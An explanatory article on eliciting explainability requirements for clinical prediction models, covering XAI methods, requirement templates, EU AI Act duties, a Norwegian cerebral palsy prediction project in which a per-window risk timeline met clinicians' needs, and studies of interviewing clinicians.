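# Finding out what explanations clinicians need from predictive models when they do not know how the models work

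## Clinical prediction models, explanations and requirements

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses data about a patient to estimate something a clinician (a doctor, nurse, physiotherapist or other professional who examines and treats patients) wants to know, such as the chance that the patient has a disease or will return to hospital within a month. Developers build most newer models by machine learning. An algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs match the recorded outcomes of past patients, so the developers do not write the medical rules themselves. Such a model can be accurate without giving its users a reason for any particular estimate.

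Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of computer science that develops methods for giving reasons for a model's predictions. Software engineers treat the separate question of which reasons a hospital system should give, and to whom, as one about requirements. They call the work of finding out what users need "elicitation", and it has proved difficult for explanations. In a Norwegian project on cerebral palsy, the clinicians could not tell the developers what they wanted explained, and researchers disagree about what a team should do in that situation.

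### What the models take in and put out

The input is often a table of data from the patient's record, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results and the number of earlier admissions. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) mentions such a model, which predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will return or die within seven days. The input can also be an image or a video. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes the Norwegian model, which takes a three-minute video of an infant and outputs a risk of cerebral palsy between 0 and 1. Some systems show a class such as "high risk" instead of the number, usually because the developers have applied a threshold to the score. If a model is well calibrated, about 23 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.23 will have the event, but the score does not show which ones.

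Röber and colleagues distinguish glass-box from black-box models. A user can trace each prediction of a glass-box model, such as a short list of weighted rules, from the patient's data to the result. Black-box models are too complex for that. The usual choice for images and video is a black-box model called a neural network, which multiplies and adds the input numbers through many layers, using weights (often millions) set during training. Developers can print out every weight, but no single weight stands for "kidney failure" or "stiff left arm", and the inputs may be the brightness of individual pixels, which have no medical meaning on their own.

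XAI methods for black-box models therefore leave the model unchanged and compute a simpler description of it afterwards. Most of these post-hoc explanations are local, meaning that they explain one prediction for one patient. A global explanation describes the whole model, such as its general logic or the kinds of patient for whom it performs badly.

### Feature attribution and other forms of explanation

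Feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered a prediction. Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates, on the day of discharge, the chance that a patient will return within 30 days. For one patient the model puts out 0.23, and the attribution looks like this:

| Item | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (the average prediction over past patients) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
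| Earlier admissions | +0.08 | 0.18 |
| Age | +0.06 | 0.24 |
| Normal sodium in the blood | −0.01 | 0.23 |

Röber and colleagues call scores of this kind arguably the most popular method in XAI. The layout here follows SHAP, a widely used way of computing them. SHAP divides the difference between the mean prediction and the patient's prediction among the inputs, so the parts always add up to that difference. The patient's prediction f(x) equals φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the mean prediction and each other φ is the part assigned to one input.

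SHAP gets a figure like 0.08 by averaging how much an input changes the expected prediction over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the expected prediction is 0.10 with no information about the patient, 0.19 given only earlier admissions, 0.17 given only age, and 0.24 given both. Earlier admissions then add 0.09 if they come first and 0.07 if they come after age, because the two inputs partly carry the same information, and the mean is 0.08. Age adds 0.07 or 0.05, with a mean of 0.06. Sodium, in this invented case, lowers the prediction by 0.01 wherever it comes. Because 20 inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, the software generally relies on shortcuts or approximations. LIME, another widely used method, alters the patient's data slightly many times, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

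These numbers describe the model's arithmetic, not the patient's illness. The +0.08 does not mean that earlier admissions made this patient sicker, or that preventing one would have lowered the real risk by any particular amount. The numbers also do not show whether 0.23 is a good estimate, because the attributions for a badly wrong prediction add up in the same way.

Four other forms are common:

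- A heat map colours the parts of an image that weighed most in the prediction, such as one region of a chest X-ray.
- Similar cases are past patients whose data resemble the present patient's, shown together with what happened to them.
- A counterfactual gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the result, for instance that with one earlier admission fewer the patient would have fallen below the hospital's threshold for "high risk".
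- A confidence score tells the user how certain the prediction is; a range of 0.15 to 0.34 around the 0.23 would be one version.

### Trust and reliance

Developers often offer explanations to try to win users' trust, a word that many writers also use for reliance. Trust is a user's belief that a system is dependable, whereas reliance is acting on its output. A doctor may trust the readmission score but never look at it, while a colleague who doubts it follows it anyway because hospital policy requires a follow-up call for every patient who scores above 0.20. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to observe decisions, ideally the same person's decision before and after seeing the output.

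Sporsem and colleagues link both over-reliance and under-reliance to misplaced trust or distrust. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and it goes with automation bias, the assumption that an advanced machine must be right. Under-reliance means dismissing a correct output, sometimes because people are reluctant to accept from a machine what they would accept from a colleague. An explanation that only raises trust is therefore not necessarily an improvement, since it may also raise trust in wrong predictions. This concern is behind Evaluative AI, the computer scientist Tim Miller's proposal that systems offer evidence for and against a user's own hypotheses instead of recommending one answer.

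### What an explainability requirement contains

A requirement states what a system must do or what qualities it must have, in terms a team can build to and check. An explainability requirement states what a system must explain, to whom, in what situation and by what means. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements* repeats the example of a navigation app that sends a commuter down an unfamiliar road because the usual one is blocked. The commuter expects an understandable reason for the detour, and the developers should write down that expectation as a requirement.

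The first attempt in software engineering to give such statements a fixed form came from Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. They had noticed that people who demanded explainability often left it unclear what they were demanding, and they hoped eventually for a standard procedure to certify systems as explainable. Their template has five slots, which the readmission model could fill as follows:

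| Slot | Meaning | Readmission model |
|---|---|---|
| System S | The system that must be explainable | The readmission model and its screen |
| Group G | The people who need the explanation | Ward doctors |
| Context C | The situation in which they need it | The discharge round, with a few minutes per patient |
| Explanandum X | The thing to be explained | One patient's risk score |
| Aspect Y | The side of that thing that matters | Which inputs raised or lowered the score |

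The full requirement is that, on the discharge round, ward doctors must be able to understand which inputs to the readmission model raised or lowered a patient's risk score. Changing any one part of this makes a different requirement. A quality manager reviewing a year of predictions would hardly care about one patient's sodium, but might well need to know whether the model errs more often for very old patients. The Berlin research institute HIIG makes the same point by comparing a radiologist, who may need to know how a model works in general, with a patient, who needs a different explanation.

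This relativity is deliberate. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), an earlier paper from the same circle, holds that a system is explainable only for a given group and with respect to a given matter. It adds that an explanation counts only if some means, whether a human expert or software, actually produces it. The paper also envisions each field having its own settled standard of what needs explaining to whom. Medicine does not seem to have one yet, since Sporsem and colleagues report that no standard practice exists for eliciting explainability requirements from end users in general.

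Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, objected that Köhl and colleagues call a system explainable if people have access to explanations, without specifying what needs explaining. The objection is only partly fair, because the template has two slots for specifying this, though it gives no guidance on how to fill them. Chazette and colleagues developed a replacement definition from a review of 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. Under this definition, a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, exactly when some explainer E can give A a body of information I that enables A to understand X in C. They wrote that X can be the system in general, its reasoning, its inner logic, the parameters inside the model, its intention, its behaviour, its decisions, its performance, or its knowledge about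 the user or the world.

This definition adds the explainer, so a team has to decide whether the explanation will come from a screen, a manual or a colleague. It also makes success depend on whether the addressee understands, which a team can test with a questionnaire or a usability trial. Understanding may not be the right test for a hospital, though, because a ward doctor could understand every bar in the readmission chart and be no better at deciding whom to send home.

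*Transparency and explainability of AI systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2023) breaks the definitions down for practical use into four components, which Sporsem and colleagues summarise as questions: to whom to explain, what to explain, in what kind of situation, and who explains. For the readmission model, the answers might be the ward doctors, the inputs behind the score, the discharge round, and the screen. A team can discuss these questions in a meeting without using technical terms such as *explanandum*.

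None of these forms specifies how good an explanation has to be. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) argues that a requirement must also cover the form of the explanation, its level of detail, and the criteria for accepting or rejecting the result. A requirement that specifies too little leads to inconsistent solutions that are hard to check, while one that specifies too much may be impossible to implement. For the readmission model, an acceptance criterion might be that, after 20 seconds with the screen, nine out of ten ward doctors can name the two inputs that raised the score most. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) keeps a shortened version of Köhl and colleagues' template as its top-level requirement and places further conditions under it, including that an explanation be both correct and measurably helpful. Correctness needs its own condition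 because a user can understand a false explanation.

### Why engineers call it non-functional

Software engineers divide requirements into functional ones, which name something the system does, and non-functional ones. Chazette and colleagues, following the requirements researcher Martin Glinz, define non-functional requirements as attributes of a system or constraints on it. "Compute a readmission risk for every patient on the day of discharge" is functional, while "show the result within two seconds" and "keep the record confidential" are non-functional. Explainability is also non-functional because it constrains how the team may build the risk calculator without adding to its purpose. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since a team will probably meet the explainability requirement by building a function, such as a bar chart. But the requirement does not specify whether to use a chart,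 a sentence or a better training course.

This classification matters for elicitation because, according to Chazette and colleagues, knowledge about non-functional requirements is hard to collect by asking. It tends to be tacit (people use it without being able to put it fully into words), scattered among many people and based on experience. Such requirements also conflict with one another. The catalogue by Chazette and colleagues lists 57 system qualities that explanations may affect, several of them both positively and negatively. For example, an explanation can speed up a judgement by supplying missing information, or slow it down because somebody has to read it. Sporsem and colleagues report a similar split in the survey in Chazette and Schneider's *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* (2020), where respondents saw gains in understanding and trust but also feared information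 overload and cluttered screens. Adding explanations can therefore have drawbacks, even when the person who asked for them is unaffected.

### Requirements that come from law

Requirements also come from the law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as one reason for the European Union's AI law that it is often impossible to find out why a system made a prediction. The law's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include emergency triage tools and AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires effective human oversight: the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation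 bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Neither article prescribes a form of explanation, and neither applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI law's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were among the reasons, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one of the standards for high-risk systems as published. Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The duties may also change. The same regulation directs the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection, so that duties under the AI law can be reduced accordingly.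 In September 2026 Germany's TÜV association, which represents technical inspection bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a pending reform of the medical-device rules could take medical devices out of the AI law altogether.

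## The cerebral palsy project in which interviews failed

To use the templates for explainability requirements, a team has to find out what belongs in each slot, and the obvious way is to ask the future users. A Norwegian team building a system that predicts cerebral palsy asked clinicians, but they could not say what they wanted explained. Sporsem and colleagues followed the team for 18 months and presented the case in April 2026 at ICSE, a large software engineering conference. The same research group had released a preliminary account in January 2025, which covers only the first two rounds of development and merges the cases of the first two infants.

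### The assessment and the model

Cerebral palsy is a lasting impairment of movement caused by an injury to the developing brain. Doctors usually diagnose it between the ages of one and two, and milder forms later, but therapy may help most in infancy, when the brain is more adaptable. The most accurate clinical test for infants under five months is the General Movement Assessment. A trained observer watches a video of the infant lying awake on its back nine to 18 weeks after the due date and looks for fidgety movements, which are small, dancing movements of the whole body. An infant without them has a high risk of cerebral palsy.

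Observers need expensive courses and constant practice, so most hospitals cannot keep a team of them. This led to the idea of letting a computer assess the videos, as the physiotherapist Lars Adde describes in *When a baby’s small movements have big consequences* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026). Adde helped bring the method to St Olavs Hospital in Trondheim and wrote the case study with three others.

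Groos, Adde and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy*, built the model from videos of 557 infants at 13 hospitals in Norway, Belgium, India and the United States. All the infants had a high risk of brain injury around birth, and 84 of them later received a diagnosis of cerebral palsy. The model works in four steps:

1. A motion tracker finds 19 points on the infant's body in every frame, such as the nose, wrists, knees and ankles, and joins them into a stick figure.
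2. The software cuts the moving stick figure into windows of five seconds.
3. For each window, 70 neural networks estimate the risk of cerebral palsy from the positions and speeds of the points and the distances between them. The median of the 70 estimates becomes the window's risk.
4. The median over all windows becomes the infant's score.

The application in the Norwegian clinic uses a cut-off of 35%. Groos and colleagues had set aside 139 of the infants to test the model, and they compared it with two certified observers who watched the same videos.

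| | Model | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Infants with cerebral palsy whom the method flagged | 15 of 21 | 14 of 20 |
| Infants without cerebral palsy whom it flagged wrongly | 7 of 118 | 13 of 115 |
| Share of flagged infants who had cerebral palsy | 68% | 52% |
| Share of unflagged infants who did not | 95% | 94% |

The observers' columns include fewer infants because their method excludes those with exaggerated movements. The figures in the first row match because Groos and colleagues set the threshold so that the model would catch about as many cases as the observers. The model raised fewer false alarms, but its higher overall accuracy (90.6% against 85.9%) could be due to chance.

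The test also has weaknesses that matter for what happened in the clinic. With only 21 cases, the true share that the model catches could be anywhere from 48% to 89%. The misses were mostly milder cases. The model flagged every infant who later could not walk, but only 58% of those with cerebral palsy who could, and 43% of those with spasticity on one side of the body. Groos and colleagues call the test external validation, but the 139 infants were a random quarter of the same pool, so the test does not show how the model performs at a new hospital. The researchers had also not validated the model on smartphone videos made at home, which St Olavs now collects before the three-month check-up.

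### Attempts to explain the model with standard methods

The model gives a score without explaining it. Groos and colleagues did not investigate whether it responds to missing fidgety movements, to other known signs such as unusual kicking, or to a pattern that nobody has described. In a project called DeepInMotion, researchers working with the model set out to explain its scores with established XAI methods.

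They started with class activation mapping (CAM) and a variant, Grad-CAM, which produce a heat map by colouring each body point on a stick figure according to its contribution to the prediction. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024) checked whether the colours matched the model's behaviour by moving body points slightly and recording how much the prediction changed. It should change a lot when the points marked as important are moved, and little when the others are. Both methods did better than random colours. Their advantage was modest on the important points (0.78 and 0.79, against 0.70 for random colours) and clearer on the unimportant points, where a lower score is better (0.53 and 0.49, against 0.70). They concluded that the explanations were reliable and named clinical interpretation as a next step.

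Other members of the project used SHAP. Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, altered the parts of a network corresponding to particular body points and found that altering the points with the highest SHAP values affected the network's accuracy most. Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024), in *Choose Your Explanation*, then compared SHAP with Grad-CAM and judged them complementary, because SHAP gives more detail about the inputs and Grad-CAM is faster. They thought LIME would be hard to use because random changes to body coordinates easily produce movements that no infant could make.

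In a later experiment, reported in *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025) slowed down or sped up parts of the stick figure and ran the altered data through the model. When they slowed the arms and right leg in low-risk windows, the median risk rose from 0.02 to 0.20. When they sped up everything except the head region in high-risk windows, it fell from 0.89 to between 0.15 and 0.36. So limb speed affects the model's predictions. Both heat maps had marked the head, neck and shoulders as important in high-risk windows, but changing how those parts moved hardly altered the prediction. Pellano and colleagues could not say what information about the head the model was using.

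*Opening the Black Box*, a doctoral thesis from the same university that brings together three studies using CAM and Grad-CAM, reports that on a standard dataset of everyday human actions, both methods identified the important body points less well than random colouring did. Their accuracy therefore depends on the model and the data. Even accurate colours fit badly with how clinicians work, because an observer in the General Movement Assessment judges the infant's movement as a whole rather than single body points.

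### Interviews and mock-ups

A small team, which included software developers and two AI researchers with experience of XAI, had to turn the model into a usable application for three clinicians in one hospital clinic. Sporsem and a colleague, Stine Rasdal Finserås, collected the material for the study from eight interviews with developers, ten meetings and 73 hours of observation.

The developers began by interviewing the clinicians about what the application should explain. The interviews produced no requirements because the clinicians could not picture how such a system would behave, so they could not say what they would want to know about it. Sporsem and colleagues also report that the terms "explainable AI" and even "AI system" were new to many of the people they studied. The developers then tried mock-ups, which are screens that imitate an application without a working model behind them,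 but these did not reveal any usable needs either.

The team could immediately fill three slots in the template by Köhl and colleagues. The system was the prediction model with its screen, the group was the clinicians, and the context was the examination at three months. The slots for what to explain and which aspect of it mattered stayed blank. The AI researchers had methods for showing which body points most influenced the predictions, and the whole team expected the clinicians to ask how the model reached them.

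### How the team got a field test

The developers ruled out laboratory tests. Sporsem and colleagues argue that needs of this kind become visible when experts do their real work, and a laboratory session would have had no infant to examine and no treatment to decide on. The remaining option was to test in the clinic, where an untested prediction could do harm. The application was not an approved medical device, and according to Norwegian SciTech News it had not yet been approved in January 2026.

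The field test could go ahead because clinicians had to examine the infant as usual and decide on the treatment before seeing the model's prediction. A wrong score could not change that decision, and the developers could still watch clinicians react to a real prediction about an infant they had just examined.

The rule probably also influenced the findings. Clinicians already had an opinion by the time they saw the score, so they naturally compared the two. A clinician who saw the score at the start of an examination might want something else, such as a warning about what to look for. The case therefore provides good evidence about clinicians who use a model to check a finished judgement, but much weaker evidence about those who use it to form one.

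### The first two infants and Hanne's question

The model agreed with the clinicians about the first infant, and the clinicians shrugged. This disappointed the developers because it gave them no hint of what was missing. But the reaction is understandable, since a prediction that repeats what someone has just concluded raises few questions.

The clinicians were worried about the second infant, but the model put the risk at 1%. A physiotherapist whom the paper calls Hanne asked which part of the video the model had based this on, adding, "It would be interesting to see if we are thinking alike." The developers had been waiting for a question about the model's reasoning, but this was not quite one. They thought Hanne wanted to know which moments the model had focused on so that she could look at them herself, and not necessarily how it worked or what patterns it had found.

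Hanne had good reason to check, because a very low score would not have been enough to dismiss the worry. In the test by Groos and colleagues, six of the 117 infants whom the model placed below its threshold had cerebral palsy, and those infants had not been selected on the basis of an experienced clinician's concern.

At this stage the developers also saw the three clinicians replay a clip from a video together. People in this field were used to replaying video. Adde and colleagues at St Olavs had assessed recordings as a team for years, and the General Movement Assessment consists of watching an infant move. The developers now had a question from a user and a working habit that suggested how to answer it. Neither had come up in the interviews.

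### The graph of five-second windows

The next examination was two weeks away, so the team had time to build only a simple feature. They added a timeline to the application that showed the model's predicted risk for each five-second interval of the video. A clinician could see where the risk rose and replay that part.

The graph took little work to build because the model had always calculated a risk for each five-second window, and the application had so far reduced these risks to a single number. Groos and colleagues had already printed such graphs for two infants in 2022. Unlike the heat maps, the graph required no additional method for explaining the network, and it could not misrepresent what the network had calculated for a given window. But it did not show why a window scored high, and the developers worried that clinicians would ask this next.

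For the third infant, the application showed a total risk of 8%, and Hanne was satisfied that this matched the examination. She and a colleague then went straight to the timeline. They noticed signs of risk in the last 30 seconds, replayed that stretch carefully, and pointed out a clenched fist and the position of a foot. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," Hanne said.

The model can give a total of 8% despite a worrying half-minute because the total is a median across its windows. Three minutes contain 36 five-second intervals, and the last 30 seconds make up six of them. High values in those six would hardly move the median, though they would have raised an average. The graph thus showed the clinicians a brief abnormal stretch that the total did not reflect, and they may well want to know about such a stretch.

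Hanne's remark may also be mistaken. The motion tracker that Groos and colleagues describe follows the wrists and ankles but not the fingers or toes, and they list fine finger and toe movements as a possible later addition. If the clinic used the published tracker, the model could not have detected the clenched fist. In that case, the clinicians' explanation for the high windows may have been a sound medical observation, but it did not describe how the model reached its predictions. Sporsem and colleagues warn more generally that users who are free to interpret a prediction may project their own reasoning onto the system, feel that they understand it, and give its output too much weight.

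### Infants four to nine

The team kept the graph for later infants. The clinicians kept replaying parts of the video and comparing their assessment with the model's, and when the two differed, they sometimes worked out an explanation themselves. This took longer than reading off a score. The assessments of infants four to seven and infant nine went much this way.

The sharpest disagreement in the study was over infant eight. The clinicians judged the risk to be low, but the model's estimate was 76%, more than twice the cut-off. Either the clinicians had missed an infant who needed early therapy, or the model had raised a false alarm that could frighten a family for a year or more. Such disagreements matter most, because a model that always agreed with experienced clinicians would add nothing to their work.

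The accuracy figures do not show whether the model or the clinicians were right about this child. In the test by Groos and colleagues, 15 of the 22 infants above the threshold had cerebral palsy. A score as high as 0.76 should make the diagnosis more likely than that, but the clinicians' low-risk judgement should make it less likely, and there is no good way to work out the combined effect. Groos and colleagues report how well the score separates infants with and without cerebral palsy, but this does not show that a score of 0.76 means a 76% chance of having it. Only the child's later development can show that the model or the clinicians were right. Sporsem and colleagues do not report it, and they may not have known it, since a diagnosis often takes one to two years or longer.

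The clinicians could use the graph to find moments they might have missed, but not to judge whether those moments justified a higher score. For that they would have needed to know what in the movement had raised the score, which the project's XAI research was meant to find out. Infant eight is therefore the weakest evidence that a timeline is enough.

### What surprised the developers

The clinicians' acceptance of the graph surprised the developers, who had expected them to ask how the model worked. As people who build neural networks, the developers wanted to know how a network arrives at its output, and they admitted assuming that physiotherapists would want the same before trusting it. Sporsem and colleagues use this finding to propose the idea of an evaluative requirement, which is a requirement that users be able to check a system's output against their own assessment.

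One developer described the work as a cycle in which each new piece of the application made the clinicians think of further explanations they needed, which the team then tried to supply in the next version. The preliminary account adds that this cycle depended on the two AI researchers staying with the team after the model was finished. In many organisations, the people who train a model hand it over to software developers and leave the project. Here, the clinicians asked their first useful question after the model was finished, and a team without AI expertise might not have known that the answer could already be obtained from the model.

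The other research still has a purpose despite the graph's success, because clinicians are not the only people who need an explanation. Norwegian SciTech News reports that approval of the tool involves being able to explain how it reaches its decisions, which a timeline of risk does not do. The timeline has nevertheless become a central part of the product. Adde, Finserås and colleagues (2026) presented the interface in *Towards early automated detection of cerebral palsy* at the annual meeting of the European Academy of Childhood Disability in June. In the subtitle, they promise explanations on the clinician's own terms.

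### Limits of the case

The study covers one clinic, three clinicians and nine infants. Sporsem and colleagues do not claim that the result holds elsewhere, and they ask for repetitions in law, finance and other fields of expert work. The setting is unusual even within medicine because the assessment already relied on video, so a clinician could check the model's output for any five seconds by watching the clip. A doctor who receives a readmission score based on laboratory values and past diagnoses cannot check it this way. The clinicians also knew the condition well. Sporsem and colleagues leave open whether the same graph would help novices, who have less judgement of their own to compare it with.

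Two of the four authors, Adde and the AI researcher Inga Strümke, were also informants in the study. The authors acknowledge that this could have influenced what people said and how the researchers interpreted it. As a safeguard, Sporsem and Finserås alone collected and analysed the data, and Adde and Strümke joined for the writing. The separation was not complete, however, because the preliminary account thanks Adde as a doctoral supervisor. Since all eight formal interviews were with developers, the evidence about clinicians rests on what Sporsem and Finserås saw and heard in the clinic.

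The paper declares that the university, the hospital and Adde may profit if the system becomes a commercial product. Adde has since co-founded In-Motion Technologies, a company with two employees that was looking for investors in January 2026. A finding that clinicians trust the system is useful to the company. This financial interest is a reason to want the study repeated by people without a stake in the system, but not a reason to doubt the observations themselves, several of which, including the shrugs and infant eight, are unflattering to the product.

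The most important gap is that the researchers recorded that clinicians' trust grew when they could compare their own assessments with the model's, but did not measure whether anyone acted on the output. The field test could not show this, because the clinicians had already decided on the treatment when the score appeared. It is therefore unknown whether the graph would have led them to accept a correct warning or resist a false one, and the study does not establish whether the warning for infant eight was correct.

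## The view that clinicians should be asked directly

The interviews that failed in the Norwegian project involved three clinicians at one clinic, and many requirements engineers would still begin the next project with interviews. Interviews, focus groups and surveys are the usual ways to find out what people need from software. Asking doctors what they want from a computer dates back at least to a 1980 survey at Stanford.

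### Reasons for asking first

Clinicians know things about a ward that developers cannot work out from patient data, such as how long they have for each patient, who will ask them to justify a decision, and which warnings they already ignore. An interviewer can learn much of this in an hour, and can follow up on vague answers and correct misunderstandings immediately. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which experts preferred interviews and workshops when users had deep knowledge of their own field, as clinicians do.

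A team can also ask clinicians early enough for their answers to influence the choice of model. If ward doctors insist on tracing every readmission score back to the patient's data, the team needs a glass-box model, and learning this before training a neural network avoids a lot of wasted work. The Norwegian team was lucky that its finished model already contained the answer to Hanne's question.

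Interviews put no patients at risk, and a survey can reach far more people than a field test. A defender of this view could therefore argue that the Norwegian team gave up on interviews too soon, and that clinicians who cannot answer need better preparation.

### Checklists of need types

One form of preparation is a list of the kinds of thing that a program might have to explain. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, built such a list from an online survey of 84 people. Each person named the three programs they had used most recently, then described what had frustrated or confused them and what they still wanted to know. The researchers found 315 needs for explanation in the answers and sorted them into five categories:

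| Type of need | Share of needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 50.5% | How to make the program sort e-mails into folders |
| System behaviour | 30.2% | Why the events in a shared calendar do not appear |
| Domain knowledge | 8.6% | What a setting called "experimental sharpening" does |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Which personal data the program stores |
| User interface | 3.5% | Why functions moved after an update |

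Only 15 of the 315 needs (4.8%) concerned an algorithm, the type closest to asking why a prediction model gave a patient a score of 0.23. This is not surprising, since most of the programs were everyday ones such as messengers, office software and social networks. But it leaves the list with few of the entries a hospital team would need most, and none for how accurate a system is or which patients' data its developers trained it on.

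### The comparison at a German consultancy

Obaidi and colleagues used this checklist to compare interviews, focus groups and a survey at a large German IT consultancy whose employees use a web-based personnel management program. The two focus groups had six members each and met in person for a little over 70 minutes. The 18 interviews were online. Participants in the interviews and focus groups saw the program, used it for three minutes, heard a short introduction to explainability, and then named what they wanted explained. Half of the participants had the checklist from the start. The others answered freely, then used the checklist to add to their answers. The online survey, which had 188 usable responses, also introduced the checklist later.

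The table gives the number of distinct needs divided by the number of participants:

| Method | Without the checklist | Checklist from the start | Checklist added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 10.67 | 11.67 | 14.78 |
| Focus groups | 3.17 | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| Survey | 1.74 | not tried | 1.94 |

Nine interviewees named 96 distinct needs before seeing a checklist and 133 after going through it. The other nine, who had the checklist from the start, named 105. Obaidi and colleagues infer that showing a checklist too early may narrow what people think of, and they recommend starting with open questions and bringing in the checklist afterwards. This is plausible, but the study compares two groups of nine without a statistical test, and a few talkative participants could account for the difference.

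Obaidi and colleagues recommend interviews when time is short, a survey when the team wants to find as many needs as possible, and both when it has the resources for both. The survey produced the longest list, 364 distinct needs, but more than a fifth of its answers repeated a need someone else had already given.

The case for combining methods rests on how little their results overlapped. With the later checklist, 105 needs came up only in interviews, 336 only in the survey, and 25 in both. This could mean that each method brings out different needs, or that the survey respondents, who wrote down only two or three needs each, named a small part of a very large set. People may also have partly made up their needs when asked. If the staff had a stable set of needs, we might expect the 188 survey respondents to have repeated more of what their nine interviewed colleagues said. The data do not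 separate these explanations, but under any of them, a team that has finished nine interviews has no reason to think its list is complete.

The counts are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. One engineer sorted the needs into types and consulted a second only in doubtful cases. Sixteen of the 133 needs from the interviews concerned missing features, which arguably call for new functions rather than explanations. In the survey, 277 people answered every question, but the analysis excluded 89 of them for answers that included nonsense and statements such as "I have no needs". Having no needs is a valid answer, and excluding people who gave it raises the average.

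The study is also weak evidence about the Norwegian problem. The participants were employees of a company that used the program, not clinicians, and the program made no predictions about patients. They had tried it minutes before the questions, whereas the Norwegian clinicians had to imagine theirs. Obaidi and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to safety-critical or AI-driven software. Above all, the study counted the needs that people stated and did not check whether anyone would read the explanations. It shows that prepared users of familiar software can name many needs, but not that they know what they need.

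### Interviews with clinicians

Clinicians can also have plenty to say about prediction models. In an early study, *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and was based on a hypothetical scenario. The intensive-care clinicians had to imagine an alarm warning them that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest they had not suspected. The emergency clinicians had to imagine a patient who looked well but whom the model rated high-risk.

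The clinicians wanted to know which of the patient's measurements had driven the prediction, so they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also wanted to see a certainty score and the changes in the patient's condition that had led to the warning. Many thought of explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. In departments where they had to act quickly, they had little use for examples of similar patients.

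The clinicians interviewed in Toronto wanted to compare the model's reasons with their own judgement, which is close to what Hanne asked for in the Norwegian clinic. The interviewers learned this without building anything, probably because their scenarios already contained a disagreement between doctor and model. The Norwegian developers had to wait until the second infant for one to occur. This is the best evidence that a well-designed interview can reveal some of what a field test would.

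However, Tonekaboni and colleagues chose clinicians who already knew machine-learning tools, and some took part in research on them. These clinicians had the vocabulary that many people in the Norwegian study lacked. Tonekaboni and colleagues report reaching saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up nothing new on the main theme. Even if ten informed people from two departments of one hospital agree, this does not show what a nurse on a general ward, or a doctor who has never seen such a tool, would say.

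A more recent study, in the Netherlands, supported clinicians with documents. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts between August and November 2024. They first asked the clinicians about their experience with AI and what information they would like to receive. Then they showed three descriptions of the same prediction model:

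- A Model Card is a record of one or two pages, a format that Google introduced, in which developers describe a model's training data, intended uses and performance.
- Model Facts is a one-page summary for clinicians, modelled on the boxes that tell patients about the benefits and risks of a drug.
- TRIPOD-AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when they publish a prediction model.

The clinicians mostly asked for information about the model as a whole, not single predictions. They wanted to know which patients the developers had trained it on, how many, and whom the developers had left out, so that they could judge whether their own patient was similar. For performance, they wanted measures they could use, such as false positives at the threshold for treatment. They found it hard to base a decision on the usual summary figure, the area under the curve, which measures how well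 a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. They also asked for specific warnings about inappropriate use, and for brief information inside the software they already had, with more detail on request.

The documents helped the clinicians state at least one of these needs more precisely. From the beginning, they had worried about whether the training data represented their own patients, but they did not know the technical name for this concern or have a clear idea of what information would settle it. When they reached the part of the TRIPOD-AI example on class imbalance (how unevenly the training cases were spread over the groups), one clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with cancer at stage N1, an early degree of spread to the lymph nodes, would still suit a patient at N2. The AI experts had raised class imbalance before seeing the example.

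Mingels and colleagues acknowledge that many clinicians seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI, which may have kept them from stating their needs fully. They included the AI experts partly because they assumed that clinicians' preferences alone would not cover everything clinicians had to know for safe use. This precaution is sensible, but it departs from the idea that a team can simply ask clinicians what they need, because some of the resulting requirements come from what experts think clinicians ought to want.

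In November 2026, part of the same team reanalysed these 2024 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds no new interviews, so the two publications are not independent support for each other. The researchers questioned their original assumption that better information would lead to appropriate use. They found that clinicians cared more about what to do with an output than about the model's inner workings, and that information one clinician needed was too much for another.

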